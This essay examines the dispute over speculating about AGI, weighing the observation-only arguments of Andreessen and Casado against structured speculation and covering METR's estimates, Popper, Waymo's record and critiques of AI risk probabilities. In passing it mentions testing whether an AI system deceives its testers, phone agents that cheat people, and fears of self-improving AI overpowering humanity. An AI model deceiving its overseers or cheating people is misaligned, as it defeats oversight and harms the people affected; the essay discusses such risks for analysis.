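# Speculating about AGI: The Dispute over Reasoning Ahead of the Evidence

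## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. People disagree about whether any such system exists yet, and even more about what one would do to society. A disagreement about method underlies these arguments. Some hold that claims and decisions about AI should rest on observation, not on imagined future systems (the observation-only view). Others accept speculation, which means putting forward a claim, or reasoning from it, before there is enough evidence to accept it. They ask the speculator to state the assumptions, reason from them step by step and say what later observation would count against the result. Speculation that meets these conditions is structured speculation.

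The events of November 2026 illustrate the dispute. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. That month Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him alongside a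 skeptic who complained that METR's report "is missing too much". Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The term AGI has several meanings. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use it for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that he looks only at generality and therefore dates AGI to the first large language models. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do while having read far less. Some critics conclude from these differences that the term is too vague to test.

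### One claim in five forms

The claim that AI systems can do the work of AI researchers is modest when it only describes what has been observed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task on their own) on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

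An extrapolation extends a measured trend beyond the data. If the agents' rate rises another 23 points over the next seven months, it will reach 69% in May 2027. If it doubles again instead, it will reach 92%. Both projections start from the same two measurements, which alone give no reason to prefer one over the other.

A forecast names an event and a date, usually with a probability. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave somewhat less than even odds that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this more likely than he does. A scenario describes in detail one way events could go, and its authors need not think it the most likely one. The best-known scenario in the field is AI 2027, also written by the AI Futures Project.

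All of these forms count as speculation when the evidence falls short, and so do claims without a date or number. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, considered what would happen if AI systems kept building better successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. She expects the resulting systems to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", though nobody has observed such a process from start to finish.

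Writers often move from an estimate to an extrapolation to a prediction of its consequences within a few lines. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz began with METR's estimate that the pace had doubled. He noted that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, and added that it would probably kill everyone if it arrived that soon. He also listed ways the estimates could be wrong. A reader can accept the estimate but reject the extrapolation, or accept both and still doubt that everyone would die.

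Anyone who relies on observation alone still has to make assumptions, including which curve to fit to the data. The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. In fitting the curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI is a linear function of the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and found that difficulty hardly rose between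 2 and 30 minutes. A system therefore moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten.

Philosophers also ask how much evidence a claim needs before it stops being speculation. In a 2019 book on speculation in science, Peter Achinstein argues that a hypothesis *h* is a speculation for those people, and only those, who do not know that evidence for it exists. On the usual probabilistic standard, a fact *e* is evidence for *h* if it raises the probability of *h* (p(*h*|*e*) > p(*h*)). Achinstein prefers a stricter standard, on which the probability of an explanatory connection between *h* and *e*, given *e*, must exceed ½. OpenAI's 46% plausibly makes the full automation of AI research a little more probable than it looked in March, so the claim already has evidence behind it by the looser standard.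 By the stricter standard, the answer depends on the probability that Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project dispute.

The philosopher Samuel Schindler has other objections to the definition. He objects in *Speculation* that someone merely ignorant of the evidence for man-made climate change would count as speculating about it, and that Achinstein is willing to call even Newton's law of gravitation a speculation. Both objections are good, and they favour asking what evidence exists and whether it suffices, rather than what one speaker knows.

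### Four separate acts

Participants in the dispute often fail to distinguish four acts: thinking about a future nobody has observed, publishing claims about it, putting a probability on those claims, and basing law on them. A mistake does more harm at each step. It wastes the thinker's time at first, but once published it can alarm readers or misdirect other researchers. Putting a probability on a claim makes it look measured, although the number may be only a subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief. A law based on the claim binds even people who never accepted the reasoning behind it.

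Published warnings can influence policy quickly. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, signed by many leading researchers. It included no date or probability. Less than two weeks later, as Fisher and Severini recount, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards the global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the experts' warnings. He did not acknowledge the deep divisions among the experts.

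A person can accept the first act and reject the last without contradiction. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, devoted the final chapter of an introductory book to the singularity, the supposed point at which technological progress changes human life beyond anything we know. She mostly criticised the idea, and she remained skeptical of this kind of long-term thinking. An economist could likewise publish a model of an economy in which AI does all the research, decline to say how probable such an economy is, and advise parliament against regulating AI developers.

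People can also support a law because it would supply missing evidence, even if they have no estimate of how likely a predicted development is. OpenAI supports a requirement that AI companies track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. A legislator could vote for this requirement while doubting that recursive self-improvement will ever get far.

### Who stands where

Techno-optimists believe that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that nobody should slow it without strong proof of harm. The observation-only view is compatible with this position, since an imagined harm is not proof. Marc Andreessen, an influential AI investor, has dismissed those who fear AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists".

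The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a milder case for observation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he writes that forecasters did the best they could without real-world data, but that OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how AI performs at actual work inside their companies, and it is time to move from being "AI theorists to being AI empiricists". He objects to extrapolations that people keep using after better data have arrived, rather than to all speculation.

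Several academic critics share the distrust of speculation but not the optimism. Some reject probabilities of AI catastrophe as baseless, and others reject the term AGI. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years and said he was skeptical of longer-term forecasts. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, critics of the AI industry, trace techno-optimism to political ideology rather than science.

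Defenders of structured speculation reply that people can reason carefully about a future before it arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early example in 2009, when he wrote that a "posthuman" future depended on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) proving feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but guaranteed neither. Because he stated them openly, critics can see which assumptions to challenge.

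Philosophers of science held versions of these positions long before anyone applied them to AI. Achinstein, as Schindler summarises him, distinguishes a conservative view, on which scientists ought not to speculate (Newton's *hypotheses non fingo*, "I feign no hypotheses"), from a moderate view, on which they may speculate if they then test the speculation empirically. He associates the moderate view with William Whewell and Karl Popper. A third, liberal view, represented by Paul Feyerabend, places no constraints on speculation. The observation-only view is close to Newton's maxim, and structured speculation is close to Popper's position. Achinstein rejects both the conservative and moderate views, because Newton did not follow his own maxim and the moderates do not say when the test has to take place. The objection to the moderates is a strong one in the case of AGI, since a claim about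 the 2040s can go untested for twenty years.

Optimists as well as pessimists speculate about AGI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s and intelligence eventually to "saturate" the universe. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written of a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". Cotra fears that AI may overpower humanity, but she also says that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

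Her colleagues at METR produce some of this evidence, and not all of it points towards danger. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on an enlarged set of tasks, some of which require judgment. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

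The commentator Richard Hanania also groups people by the evidence they rely on, rather than by whether they are hopeful or fearful. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* (2026), he says that people who regard AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect either unlimited prosperity or destruction listen to people who work in the industry. This is one side's description of the other, and the critic Hanania was answering had in fact appealed to measured trends, including METR's.

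### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that experts disagree more about the history and philosophy of technological change than about the technology itself. They set aside whether AGI would do good or harm and ask the prior question of whether AI will transform society at all. Transformationalists believe that AGI is on the horizon and will profoundly alter society. Skeptics, a more mixed group, doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations.

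Both camps have a strong and a weak variant. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he considers the transformation inevitable, while Bostrom is a weak one because he considers it likely. The forecaster Theodore Modis is a weak skeptic because he makes long-term predictions about technology much as Kurzweil does, but expects growth to level off. Strong skeptics such as Boden and Acemoglu doubt that such predictions are worth making, or that anyone can make them meaningfully. Modis and Acemoglu both doubt the singularity, but Modis's method is closer to Kurzweil's than to Acemoglu's.

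According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a position must answer three questions, if only tacitly, and the answers are "not liable to scientific proof". Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we tell if we had built it? Over what span of time is it reasonable to predict technology? Will technological development accelerate, hold steady or stagnate? To address the third question, they compare the growth of bottlenecks (B), which hold progress back, with the growth of innovations (I), which break through them. If B > I, each advance takes more effort than the last and technology stagnates. If B = I, progress continues at a roughly steady rate. If B < I, every innovation makes later ones easier, which leads to Kurzweil's singularity.

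The long quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis shows why more data may not end such a disagreement. Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book on the singularity. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in that data, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the flattening will take. METR's researchers face the same difficulty with time horizons. They fit an exponential because they have seen no sign of a slowdown, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, and fitting an S-curve to that part alone can give wildly different ceilings from small differences in the data.

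Fisher and Severini conclude that the transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument, since they need a favourable answer to all three questions, and that the strongest form of their position is closer to faith in technology than to science. They regard the weaker form as difficult but not impossible to defend. They want governments to include philosophers of history and of science, epistemologists and political theorists among the experts they consult. They also warn that a belief in inevitable AGI can help bring AGI about, because companies and states that hold it will race one another to be first.

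Their argument works better for the large question than for the particular predictions derived from it. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. The American figure is now roughly 92%. He had called his prediction notional, but the usage figures were enough to show that it was wrong, without any philosophy of history.

Part of the question about acceleration has also become measurable since Fisher and Severini wrote. At Anthropic, METR tried to establish whether AI is speeding up AI research, which is the case B < I on a small scale. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the faster pace to the use of AI and saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, though METR had little confidence in either judgment. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that growth in spending and other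 inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The argument is now about what is causing the faster pace, and the measurements have not yet settled it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the researchers who saw it were unsure how to put it together.

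## The techno-optimist case for relying on observation

Techno-optimists take unsettled evidence of this kind as a reason to leave AI developers alone. Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument in 2023. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, developed it in more detail in 2024. Both men invest in AI companies and stand to lose money if governments restrict those companies, which is a good reason to check their claims before accepting or rejecting them.

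### Andreessen's three questions

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) responded to people who fear that AI will kill everyone. Some of them wanted to ban AI development, and he accused some of being ready for airstrikes on data centres. He called their position non-scientific and asked what their testable hypothesis was, what would show it to be false, and "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" He said they mostly replied that nobody can prove the disaster won't happen.

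The third question matters most to anyone who has to make a decision. People who live below a dam need to know what water level should make them leave, not only that the dam could fail. Some AI companies have tried to define similar warning levels. In *AI Safety Regulations*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz asked Casado about policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that listed worrying capabilities and set thresholds for them. Anthropic's policy at the time committed the company to solve the problem or stop scaling up its models once it began to see such capabilities. Casado did not object to companies adopting such policies voluntarily, but he did not want regulators to impose them on everyone.

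Andreessen also gave two arguments that the danger is unreal. One is that AI cannot want to kill anybody, because it is mathematics and code that people own and control, and evolution never shaped it to fight for survival. He considers the fear a category error, like expecting a toaster to come alive. But this does not show that AI is harmless. Labenz described products on sale in 2024 that phone a stranger and keep talking until they achieve the customer's goal or the stranger hangs up. Such a program can cheat people without being alive, and whether a more capable one could do much worse depends on its abilities.

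The other argument is historical. Andreessen writes that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, and he points to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old warnings that look foolish today. He concedes that many technologies had bad results and that a panic does not show there is nothing to worry about. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone has ever predicted a bad outcome correctly and, if so, whether the archive includes those people. The objection is sound, because a collection of failed warnings cannot show how often warnings fail.

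### Casado's argument from experience

Casado, who ran physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory before taking a doctorate in computer systems, told Labenz that the past is probably the best predictor of the future. In his account, AI has progressed steadily for about 80 years, through periods of enthusiasm and disappointment. Each time a program mastered something, people thought AGI was close, then noticed that the program could do only that one thing. He expects language models to become one more useful tool.

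Casado then argues that growth which looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve. He expects the curve to flatten because of scaling laws, the measured relationships between a language model's performance and the resources used to train it. By his reading, each further improvement of a given size takes about ten times as much computing power, so six improvements take a million times as much, and no company can keep paying for that.

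Labenz agreed that progress would probably level off, but doubted that it would do so below human ability. He recalled the joke about two men who meet a bear, in which each man only has to outrun the other. An S-curve can flatten far above human performance as easily as below it, so Casado needs a reason beyond the curve's shape to expect progress to level off below human ability.

He finds one in the claim that the world is heavy-tailed, meaning that most kinds of cases a system might meet are rare. Most Google searches, for example, repeat common ones, but most distinct searches are rare. A system can therefore do well on nearly everything it meets in a day and still fail at most of the new things people ask of it.

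Casado illustrates this with a start-up whose chatbot answers 90% of a company's requests for computer help. An investor finds that 85% of those answers are password resets. Suppose the help desk receives 1,000 requests. The chatbot answers 900, of which 765 are password resets and 135 are something else. People still answer the other 100. Casado counts each kind of request once and estimates that people still have to handle half of the kinds. The amount of work saved depends on how long each request takes. If a reset takes two minutes and every other request takes an hour, the chatbot does about 62% of the work.

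Casado thinks language models are in the same position as this chatbot. He says they average over what people have written, so they become less accurate where examples are scarce, as with anything new. He had been looking at AI companies almost full time for three years and had not seen a general AI office worker that covered its cost.

People cope with the same heavy-tailed world, so Labenz asked what they can do that the models cannot. Casado answered that people look at the world and invent concepts for it, such as "rock" or "tree", whereas a model learns from text that already contains those concepts. He calls this "distribution in, distribution out".

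Labenz offered a counterexample from biology. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained a model called Evo only to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from bacteria and the viruses that infect them. The researchers then altered a gene and checked whether the model's predictions of the DNA that followed became less confident. If confidence fell sharply, they inferred that the gene was essential to the organism, although no human had written the concept of an essential gene into the data.

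Casado accepted that models can learn in this way within specialised fields, and compared it to the simulations of his youth, which relied on laboratory measurements of how materials behave. He doubted that a model good at biology would also be good at chess or flying an aeroplane. With that concession, his claim that only people find useful concepts in raw data holds only outside specialised fields, and he gave no reason why one system could not cover many such fields. Labenz expected developers to try this by training a single model on text, biology, weather and much else.

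### How long the last part takes

Self-driving cars are Casado's main example. In the mid-2000s a team led by Sebastian Thrun won a driverless-vehicle race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and many people thought robotaxis were nearly ready. Twenty years and almost $100 billion later, Casado said, the unit economics of self-driving (what each ride costs and earns) were still three times worse than Uber's. Driving ought to be one of the easier problems, since a car moves in two dimensions along marked streets.

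When a machine can do most of a task, Casado expects people to change its surroundings instead of waiting for it to become more general. Nobody has built a machine that picks strawberries as cheaply as a person does, but growers can make the job much easier by planting the strawberries in particular rows and adding visual cues. He expects streets and websites to change in a similar way.

Self-driving cars were chosen as an example because they developed slowly, so they cannot show how often such projects go slowly. In 1999 Casado worked at IBM on a project whose researchers hoped to calculate how proteins fold from the basic forces between atoms, given enough computing power. They did not succeed, but two decades later DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein structures with great accuracy by learning from known ones, without calculating the physics step by step. An estimate of how AGI will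 develop that is based on self-driving cars will therefore differ from one based on protein folding. The set of past cases used for such an estimate is called its reference class, and experience alone does not determine which class AGI belongs to.

Casado, who worked on nuclear weapons, accepts special precautions for any single mechanism with massive destructive power, even before it has caused a catastrophe. His examples are chain reactions and replicating organisms, both of which grow exponentially. He sees no sign that computer systems behave like this.

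### Marginal risk

A few months after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, Casado (2024) applied this outlook to legislation in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. He argues that governments should keep their existing rules for computer systems and add new ones only for the marginal risk of AI. He defines marginal risk as a new class of risk, brought by a new technology, that requires a "paradigmatic shift" in policy. The internet brought such risks. Connecting computers let worms spread from machine to machine for the first time, and the countries that relied most on computers became the most vulnerable.

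Marginal risk usually has a simpler meaning, the risk that a new technology adds to what existing technology already poses. It is the harm to expect from criminals who have the new tool as well as the old ones, minus the harm to expect if they had only the old ones. Calculating it this way guards against blaming a new technology for harm that people can do without it, a common mistake that Casado once made himself. A caller persuaded his parents that their son was in prison and needed $10,000, and his father was about to leave the house with the money. Casado publicly blamed AI voice cloning. But the police already knew the gang, and the caller turned out to be a man who had muffled his own voice without using AI.

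The two definitions give different results when AI makes an old crime easier to commit. Suppose a gang that used to make fifty fraudulent calls a day can make ten thousand with AI. R₁ − R₀ is large, so the usual definition gives legislators a reason to look into it, but Casado's may not, since telephone fraud is an old class of crime. He told Labenz that it is not a paradigm shift if AI can do what criminals already can. The usual definition is the better guide, because the victims of the extra calls lose their money whether or not the type of crime is new.

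Either way, somebody has to measure R₁, and Casado's main complaint is that few people had. In late 2024 he found that discussion of AI's marginal risks was still largely research questions and hypotheticals, and he cited the alarms over GPT-2 and election deepfakes as warnings against legislating on that basis. His rule works well for a technology that changes slowly, but a measurement of AI applies to the models that existed at the time, and a reassuring result may not hold for their successors.

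### Which claims an observation can refute

Andreessen's demand for falsifiable hypotheses goes back to Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific statement must be open to refutation by some possible observation. Popper showed that whether a statement can be refuted depends on its logical form. Three claims about AI differ in form and therefore in whether they can be refuted, assuming an agreed definition of AGI or of the task in each case.

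| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will exist some day | One AGI | Nothing, since it could always come later |
| AGI will exist by the end of 2030 | One AGI before the deadline | No AGI when the deadline passes |
| AI will never do X | Nothing, however long AI fails at X | One AI that does X |

Popper placed claims of the first form outside empirical science. These are claims that something exists, with no place or time specified. Natural laws take the third form. He noted that the conservation of energy amounts to the claim that there are no perpetual motion machines, which a single working machine would refute.

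Andreessen's demand is therefore partly justified. If someone says only that AI could one day kill everyone, no observation could ever count against the claim. Adding a date and a definition would make it testable. Adding a probability makes testing harder again, because someone who gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 would not be refuted whether it arrived or not. Only a long series of such forecasts can show whether the forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

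But falsifiability does not show which claims are true. "AGI will exist some day" and "AGI will never exist" contradict each other, so one of them is true, yet only the second counts as scientific by Popper's criterion. A government that ignored every unfalsifiable claim would in practice be acting as if AGI will never exist, without any evidence for that. Popper also did not think unfalsifiable ideas were worthless. His example was atomism, which began as philosophical speculation and became a testable theory only many centuries later.

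The criterion helps least when the event in question is a catastrophe. The claim "AI will never kill everyone" is falsifiable, but nobody would survive to see it proved false. People can safely test smaller claims that the fear implies, such as the claim that a particular system will deceive its testers under stated conditions. Those who fear AI can and should offer Andreessen claims like that.

Andreessen has some difficulty meeting his own standard. He writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", which a single lost job would refute. Jacobs points out that few people still tend looms for a living, and he takes Andreessen to mean that technology always makes other jobs possible. That version is much harder to refute, because new jobs might still be coming at any given moment, and Andreessen says that if AI took those too, the cycle would repeat.

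Casado gave a better answer when Labenz asked what would change his mind. He said he would concede if AI models could simulate nonlinear physical systems for longer than conventional simulations can. His example was a heavy liquid resting on a lighter one. When the boundary is disturbed, the two mix in turbulent patterns whose details nobody has been able to predict despite decades of trying. This is a real test that Casado could lose, but it is less clear whether it bears on the danger. Labenz pointed out that people do not simulate the universe either. They look at their surroundings and choose a next step, and he said an AI system that chose better steps than people do would worry him whether or not it could predict turbulence. Casado replied that anything that acts in the physical world has to simulate at least part of it.

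### Popper on predicting knowledge

A second argument of Popper's helps the techno-optimists more. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history so far as it depends on new knowledge. The second premise rests on the logical point that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already know its content, so it would no longer be a future discovery.

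If AGI requires ideas that nobody has had yet, its arrival depends on the kind of event that Popper thought unpredictable. Labenz, who takes the prospect of AGI seriously, told Casado that research breakthroughs are the most unpredictable element. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law. Unlike a law, which holds everywhere, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and one that has persisted for centuries can change within a decade. His warning applies to anyone who extends a curve of AI progress without asking what keeps it rising.

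Popper himself said the argument allows predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, including in economics. If engineers can reach AGI by doing more of what they already know how to do, the argument is at most a weak objection to forecasting when they will. A person can also expect researchers to solve a problem without knowing what the solution will be, as a company does when it sets up a laboratory.

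Popper's arguments count against techno-optimists as well as their opponents. If nobody can predict discoveries, nobody can know that the ones needed for AGI won't be made, or that AI will find a cure for every disease. Popper also denied that past regularities ever justify a belief about the future, which undermines Casado's starting point of eighty years of steady progress.

### Promises are speculation too

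The main objection to the techno-optimists is that they speculate as freely as the people they criticise. Andreessen promises every child a tutor with infinite patience and knowledge. He expects AI to help people take on challenges from "curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel", and says it may bring the greatest economic boom of all time. A few months later, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he predicted that the world's population could easily grow to 50 billion people, and then far beyond as humanity settles other planets, as Jones (2023) reported in Fortune. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, called this vision utopian.

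Andreessen's three questions are as hard to answer for these promises as for the warnings. Like "AGI will exist some day", "AI will cure all diseases" has no date. Casado's essay is more careful, since he points to things he says AI can already do, such as driving more safely than people and diagnosing better than doctors. But he too asks readers to weigh AI's "tremendous potential", which is a claim about the future. Anyone who argues that the losses from regulation are too great has to estimate the benefits it would prevent, and nobody has observed those.

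The best reply is that optimists and pessimists ask different things of other people. An investor who is wrong about a cure loses money he chose to risk, while a legislator who is wrong about a catastrophe stops other people from building something useful, though they never agreed to accept that risk. In a free society, therefore, whoever wants to restrict others bears the burden of proof, and an optimist who asks only to be left alone does not have to prove that the cures will come. Casado makes this argument when he asks advocates of new AI laws to show first that AI differs in kind from other software.

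This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it depends on the presumption of freedom, which is strong when the risk falls on those who choose it. When the risk may fall on bystanders, societies often require a maker to show that a product is safe before selling it, as with aircraft and medical devices. Casado supports regulating software in such products. He also thought it fair for Labenz to expect a company that sells autonomous phone agents to make the agents refuse plainly criminal requests.

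Labenz pressed the same point by comparing two gene-editing technologies. CRISPR changes a gene in one organism, whereas a gene drive copies itself into later generations until it spreads through the entire population. Casado agreed that this difference matters and that a mechanism with massive destructive power calls for precaution. Whether AI is more like CRISPR or a gene drive is a factual question, and assigning the burden of proof only determines what to do until that question is answered.

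Andreessen also claims more than the presumption of freedom can support. According to 404 Media, the manifesto describes impeding AI as "a form of murder". Its list of names for bad ideas includes existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of proof is no reason to ignore a serious danger. To support the accusation of murder, Andreessen has to show that AI would have saved particular numbers of lives and that restrictions would prevent it. That requires the kind of forecast he refuses to accept from his opponents. In the earlier essay he even predicts that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world", which is hard to reconcile with his assurance that AI is a computer program like any other.

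### Casado's expectations in the light of 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has grown a great deal since Casado made his remarks about self-driving in 2024. It gives more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in 15 American cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. It has about 4,000 cars, and InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* reports that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027.

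Waymo's safety record is good by its own figures, which El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) summarises. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five cities with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Casado had expected people to alter the streets to suit the machines, but Waymo's cars have driven these miles on streets built for human drivers.

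Casado's doubts about the economics have held up better. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that this division took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue had risen 8% in a year and its loss 43%. Nobody can work out the cost of a ride from these figures, because the division includes other businesses and a company opening in new cities spends money long before it earns any. The figures neither confirm nor refute Casado's claim that self-driving was three times worse than Uber, but they give no sign that driverless rides are profitable.

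Costs may be falling. Banyan Hill's *The Robotaxi Race Just Got Serious*, an investment newsletter, repeats industry estimates that put Waymo's newest vehicle at under $60,000 before tariffs and other expenses, compared with well over $100,000 for some older ones. Waymo has not disclosed what its new driving system costs. Investors valued the company at $126 billion in February 2026, but that valuation is a forecast of profits, so someone who relies only on observation should give it little weight.

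Waymo's driverless cars have had trouble with the heavy tail of rare situations on the road. In November 2026 California barred them from its freeways, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Three of the cars had entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026) lists complaints from Uber, Waymo's partner in two cities, that the cars dropped out of service in bad weather and drove past stopped school buses. It also reports that dozens of empty Waymo cars blocked a street in Atlanta in May.

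These failures are compatible with the safety figures. Waymo's cars do much better than people per mile, but they still fail in some kinds of situations that most human drivers handle without much thought. Casado drew the same distinction with his help desk. Waymo's own managers seem to share his view of the last part. In August 2026 the company described the attempt to develop driver-assistance software step by step into full self-driving as a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took the remark to be aimed at Tesla.

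Robotaxis became a large service before they became a profitable or complete one, despite the slow last part of their development. Anyone who had inferred from Casado's argument in 2024 that they would stay marginal until engineers had mastered the exceptions would have been wrong.

It is too early to check Casado's prediction about AI agents. Labenz asked him whether an assistant in 2027 could read an invitation to an event in New York and book the flight and the hotel. Casado guessed that agents would get "80% there" by doing the easier part of the work, and that people would then redesign websites to help them with the rest. The 2026 figures on agents cover other kinds of work. AI models failed to design a useful evaluation for METR, which fits Casado's view that agents struggle with new tasks, but neither that failure nor the progress of OpenAI's coding agents is much evidence about booking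 a hotel. A fair test in 2027 would include both ordinary and awkward trips, use websites that had not been redesigned for agents, and count successes for each kind of trip as well as in total.

Casado told Labenz that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, and that "even a shred of evidence" of exponential behaviour in computer systems would be enough to start a conversation about special rules for AI. METR's later, tentative judgment that AI accounts for most of the faster pace at Anthropic seems to be more than a shred of evidence, though it falls well short of showing a runaway process.

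## Critics who reject the probabilities and the term AGI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on any of the figures people give for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. They think people forget to ask about AI because most probabilities do come from a sound method, so a number looks better founded than an opinion in words.

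Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on forecasts of existential risk, but not to academics making such forecasts or companies using them for their own decisions. They argue that a government that takes something away from people must give them reasons. If it stopped developers from releasing AI models openly, it would have to justify the decision to everyone who stood to benefit from those models, and citing a 10% risk without explanation would not be enough. The forecaster therefore has to be able to persuade a skeptic. They think this can be done only by pointing to past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

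### Past cases and theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by looking at similar drivers. The estimate may shift by 20% or so depending on the data they choose, but they can tolerate that. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, known for his long study of forecasting, has argued that a Greek exit from the eurozone merely seemed unique in 2015. A forecaster could have grouped it with other failed negotiations, other states' withdrawals from international agreements, or other forced changes of currency.

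People who forecast extinction from AI have tried several reference classes, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. That seems right. But they concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, since no event has one obviously correct class. Their objection therefore weakens an estimate without ruling it out, and they give no rule for how much past cases can differ from AI before an estimate based on them becomes useless.

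Theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They use these to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They use data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, to calculate how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. The frequency of impacts above that size gives the probability of catastrophe.

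Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate, so they do not hold the observation-only view. They allow extrapolation far beyond the data when physics gives a reason to expect the curve to continue, but they find no comparable reason for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain, and then making further assumptions about how many that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker than those in the asteroid model. Even a correct estimate of the computing power needed would not show whether people could control an AGI.

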